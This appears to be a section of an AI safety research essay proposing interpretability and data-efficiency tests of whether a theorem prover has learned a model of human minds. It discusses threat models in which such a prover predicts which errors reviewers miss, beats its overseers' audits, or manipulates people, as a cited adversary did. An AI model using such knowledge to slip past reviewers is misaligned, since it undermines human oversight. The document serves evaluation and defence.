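A researcher could train two provers with the same architecture and compute, one on human problems and the other on conjectures it generates from axioms. If both predict student difficulty equally well, the match probably comes from the mathematics. If only the prover trained on human problems still predicts student difficulty after the researcher controls for machine difficulty, the extra information came from those problems. That result would rule out a pure task statistic, but it wouldn't show whether the prover had learned a population regularity or a model of human minds.

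Minimo was the first candidate for the axiom-trained side, but it can't reuse its own theorems. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a system that can. It starts from three axioms and one rule of inference for propositional logic. After each round of search, it adds to its library general theorems that it has trouble proving again, and the final library has 38 of them. The system proved 30% of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook, while GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 23% under the same rules.

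The library suggests how far naturalness can arise without people. One of its theorems is ¬A → (A → B), the familiar principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Another is

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))),

which Ota and colleagues describe as useful in proofs though not obviously so at first glance. Being able to reuse theorems apparently leads a system to some of the lemmas that people value, along with others that they would probably not have picked. A prover's preference for a human-looking lemma is therefore weak evidence that it learned the preference from humans.

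The two provers would also differ in what they had practised. Chen and Li (2026) say in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that systems generating their own conjectures tend to drift towards artificially complex theorems that aren't fundamental. They propose a way of choosing conjectures that keeps the collection more diverse. It would help to add a third prover, trained on machine-generated statements with the same topics and proof lengths as the contest problems. If it matches students as well as the prover trained on contest problems does, the contest problems contributed nothing specifically human.

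Today's axiom-trained systems are too weak for a decisive result. Even with student results for all 45 of the human-written theorems in Minimo's tests, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.37 and 0.76, so the experiment could detect only a very large difference between two provers.

### Removing the signal and watching the prover

None of these comparisons shows whether the prover uses the signal. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a way to test this in *Amnesic Probing*. They fit a linear probe, delete from the activations the directions it relies on, and repeat on what is left until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered activations. As controls, they delete the same number of random directions and, separately, restore the deleted information to see whether performance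 recovers.

Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin had no such effect, although a probe could read that information with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much the model depended on the property.

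For a prover, the researcher should remove only the part of human difficulty that machine difficulty doesn't predict, for the reason given in connection with Harding's criteria. A separate probe should then confirm that machine difficulty is still readable. The researcher would record three kinds of change:

- how much search each proof takes and how many proofs the prover finds
- which lemmas and tactics it tries first
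- the style of its proofs, such as their length and how closely they resemble human-written ones.

If the signal is a task statistic, removing the human part should have no more effect than removing random directions. Removing machine difficulty as well should make the search less efficient, since George and colleagues showed that an estimate of the remaining steps can guide a search without any information about people. If the prover uses a population regularity, its habits might change, for example by no longer trying short elementary proofs first. Removing a model of human minds could have the same effect on proofs, so changes in search wouldn't distinguish it from a population regularity. If a system's reward depends on reviewers' approval, the statements it writes for them are a better place to look.

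Interventions of this general kind are feasible in Lean provers. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) added chosen directions to the activations of several provers. This led to proofs that the unaltered provers had missed, but also to some new failures. None of the directions were related to human difficulty.

Deleting only the probe's own direction, the usual shortcut, is unreliable. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tried it on small networks that track things like the depth of nested brackets. Suppose a network stores the same number twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. If that copy is deleted, the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second. In one network, the deletion reduced accuracy on the task by about a third, yet a refitted probe still read the variable perfectly. Because the variable was still there, the drop didn't show that the network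 needed it. In two larger pretrained models, by contrast, repeated deletion reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3%.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges an intervention by whether it completely removes the target and whether it leaves other properties alone. Both criteria matter here because human and machine difficulty overlap so much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two methods that should remove the target more precisely, but even a clean linear deletion can leave behind information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

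Another option is activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela. They altered a position slightly, then copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original. To find informative alterations, they kept those that changed Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network. A researcher could instead pair Lean statements that need equal amounts of search but have very different student failure rates. If swapping the difficulty signal between them leaves the search unchanged, the prover probably isn't using the part that tracks human difficulty. No two statements differ only in their student failure rates, though, so the result would have to hold over many pairs.

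### Changing the people instead of the problems

The most direct test for a model of human minds is to keep the problems fixed and change who attempts them. A Lean statement doesn't indicate who will read it, so the researcher has to look in the activations for variables that represent people.

Researchers could start with group differences, which psychometricians already measure as differential item functioning. They would fit a separate probe to each of two groups' results on half the problems, subtract one probe's predictions for the remaining problems from the other's, and compare the result with the real differences. If the representation is a task statistic, the probes should predict almost none of the difference. If it is a population regularity, it should fit the group it came from and be of little use for the others. If it is a model of human minds, a few adjustable variables should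 account for many groups.

Differences in topic can make the test succeed misleadingly. If one group skipped geometry, any signal that a problem is geometry will predict the difference in difficulty between the groups, so the comparison has to stay within topics. Measurement noise can also make good predictions look poor. Suppose each group's measured difficulties have a reliability of 0.97, meaning that 97% of their variance is real, and the two sets correlate 0.95. The reliability of the difference is then (0.97 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), which is only 0.40. Even perfect predictions would correlate at most √0.40, about 0.63, with the measured differences.

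Specific wrong answers are probably more revealing. Lean can refute 0.35 > 0.4 and 0.3 > 0.4 with about the same effort, but pupils who think that longer decimals are larger accept only the false claim about 0.35. The researcher would look for a direction in the activations that ranks false statements by how many pupils believe them. Counting digits would be enough for decimals, so the researcher would then test the same direction on a different mistake, such as adding fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gives 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Both mistakes treat the parts of a number as separate whole numbers. A model of human minds might have one variable for that, whereas a population regularity could store the two mistakes separately, and a task statistic would contain neither.

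A researcher can control what people know by teaching a new method to randomly chosen classes while the others spend the time on something else. The researcher then finds a change to the network's activations that reproduces the lesson's effect on how hard students find some problems, and tests that change on new problems. A harder test is to predict the effect of a different lesson, or of giving students calculators, before seeing the results. Only a model of human minds should predict these effects roughly correctly once the researcher adjusts its variables for skills and memory.

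A prover that only estimates how much a new lemma would help it could still pass the first part of this test. To rule this out, the researcher should look at effects that a change of tools doesn't explain, such as students forgetting the method after a month. The researcher could also check that the predictions for the taught classes fit those classes better than they fit the others.

### How much human data the prover saves

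A researcher who can't find a model of human minds in the prover with probes can still test whether the prover needs less data than a control network to learn to predict human results. The researcher fine-tunes both networks on a small dataset of human results, enlarges it in steps, and records how accuracy improves. The control should have the same size and architecture and as much training on formal mathematics, but on statements that people had no part in choosing.

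*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a way to put the whole learning curve into one number. The network predicts each batch of results after training only on earlier batches, and the cost is

L = −Σ log₂ p(result | problem, earlier results),

in bits. A network that learns quickly has a low total. Hewitt and Liang used the amount of data in a related way. They found that probes trained on fewer examples could keep their accuracy on parts of speech while becoming worse at random labels, presumably because a real regularity takes fewer examples to learn.

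Suppose the control network needs 20,000 student answers to reach a correlation of 0.80 with failure rates, and the prover needs 2,000. The researcher then gives both networks the measured machine difficulty of every problem. If the control now needs only 2,200 answers, nearly all of the prover's advantage came from a task statistic. If it still needs 12,000, the prover probably contains information more specific to people.

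The ratio also needs to be read against what the data costs. A testing company could supply 18,000 answers easily, so saving them adds little risk. In language models, the cost is already low. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 640 AMC problems to fit their probes and 160 to choose the settings, and these were enough for correlations above 0.8. (Each label summarises many students, so the number of answers behind them is much larger.)

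Predicting which errors reviewers miss in formal statements would also be more worrying than predicting failure rates, so it is a better target inside mathematics. Outside mathematics, the test needs tasks that a prover can read without learning English, since English text contains a lot of information about people. Dezfouli and colleagues' squares game would work, because a game is only a sequence of choices and rewards. If a prover could match their simulated player with data from 50 people instead of 484, while the control network needed nearly all of them, the prover's developers should be alarmed.

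A task statistic should give a head start only in mathematics, and that head start should disappear once the control network has machine difficulty. A population regularity should reduce the data needed to learn about the group it describes. A model of human minds should also reduce the data needed to learn about new groups and to predict which wrong answers they give. If the model has variables for memory or learning in general, it may reduce the data needed in the squares game too.

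A prover may be a better learner in general than the control network. Repeating the test with a target unrelated to people, such as another machine's failures, would help check for this. A head start of the same size on both targets would suggest general ability. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may also miss something in the network that more data or a better method would reveal, so a small head start is only a rough guide to what the network contains.

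### What each grade predicts

| Test | Task statistic | Population regularity | Model of human minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | beats them | beats them | beats them |
| Removing machine difficulty | almost nothing remains | some match with students remains | some match with students remains |
| Prover trained from axioms | matches students as well as the prover trained on human problems | matches them less well | matches them less well |
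| Deleting the human part of the signal | no more effect than deleting random directions | may change habits, such as which lemmas come first | may change habits, or statements written for reviewers |
| Changing the people | predictions stay the same | needs new results for each group or lesson | follows groups, wrong answers and lessons |
| Human data saved | none once the control has machine difficulty | some, for one group in mathematics | some for new groups, perhaps outside mathematics |

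The entries assume that the measurements work and that the prover uses whatever it contains. But a network can encode information without depending on it, as BERT does with phrase boundaries. A prover that contains a population regularity could therefore still give the result in the first column when the researcher deletes the signal.

### From results to safety claims

Suppose almost none of the difficulty signal remains after the researcher removes machine difficulty, the axiom-trained prover matches students as well as the tested prover does, and the tested prover reduces the need for human data no more than machine difficulty explains. The tested prover's developers can then reasonably claim that the signal is a task statistic and no reason to reject the design. They can't claim that the prover contains no information about people, because every competent prover contains some. They also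 haven't shown that it has no model of human minds, since the probes examined only one signal. The data-saving test covers more of the network, so it better supports a claim about the prover's usable capacity to model people.

If some match with students remains but doesn't follow changes in the people, the developers must drop the claim that their restriction kept out human-specific information. They could still argue that the prover has no usable capacity to steer anyone, but that argument would have to rest on the prover's reward and its channels to people, because Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary needed only a population regularity to choose a harmful order of shapes. Before relying on this argument, the developers should test whether the signal predicts reviewers' mistakes, and avoid rewarding the prover for approval of statements it wrote itself.

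A signal that tracks lessons and specific misconceptions would be good evidence of a model of human minds. The restriction would then have failed at its main purpose, and people overseeing the prover should treat it like any other AI that models them. The prover might still have no objective that uses the model, but its developers could no longer cite its ignorance of people as a safeguard.

Some results matter regardless of the grade. If deleting the human part of the signal changes which statements a system submits to its reviewers, the system is using information about people in a decision where doing so can cause harm. If the prover has a large head start in the squares game but its difficulty signal looks like a task statistic, the relevant information is probably elsewhere in the network.

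A negative result should come with a limit on what the test could have missed. With 400 problems, a measured partial correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.15, which is under 0.02 bits per problem by the rough formula used earlier. This limit applies only to what a linear probe can read from the layers tested. The model might encode the information nonlinearly, or only partway through a long search.

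A partial remedy is to plant a model of human minds in a copy of the prover. The researcher fine-tunes the copy on results from many groups of students before and after different lessons, confirms that its predictions follow the changes in those results, and then runs the same tests on it. If the tests don't detect the planted model, their finding no such model in the original prover is very little evidence that it lacks one. Detecting the planted model would be encouraging, though a model that arose without such training might be represented differently.

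A test result also applies only to the network tested. Later training can add a model of human minds that was missing, especially if the training uses reviewers' ratings or ordinary text. Developers could refit their probes at each stage of a prover's training, as Lugoloobi and Russell did with a language model. The data-saving test also gives an estimate of how little human data would change the result.

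### The costs of being wrong

If a prover is wrongly passed, its overseers could trust audits that it has learned to beat. Wrongly rejecting a prover wastes the money spent on it and may send its developers back to general-purpose language models, which contain far more information about people.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate provers contain a usable model of people, and that the tests flag 8 of the 10 along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. About 31% of the flagged provers (8 of 26) would then have such a model, compared with about 3% of those that pass (2 of 74). Most of the flagged provers would therefore be harmless, even though the tests are fairly accurate.

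Whether to reject a flagged prover depends on how bad it is to wrongly pass one compared with wrongly rejecting one. If it is 20 times as bad, developers should reject any prover with more than a 1 in 21 chance of containing a usable model, which includes every flagged one. But if the alternative is a general language model, wrongly rejecting a prover is much worse than it would otherwise be. If wrongly passing one is then only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 3, and developers should keep a prover with a 31% chance.
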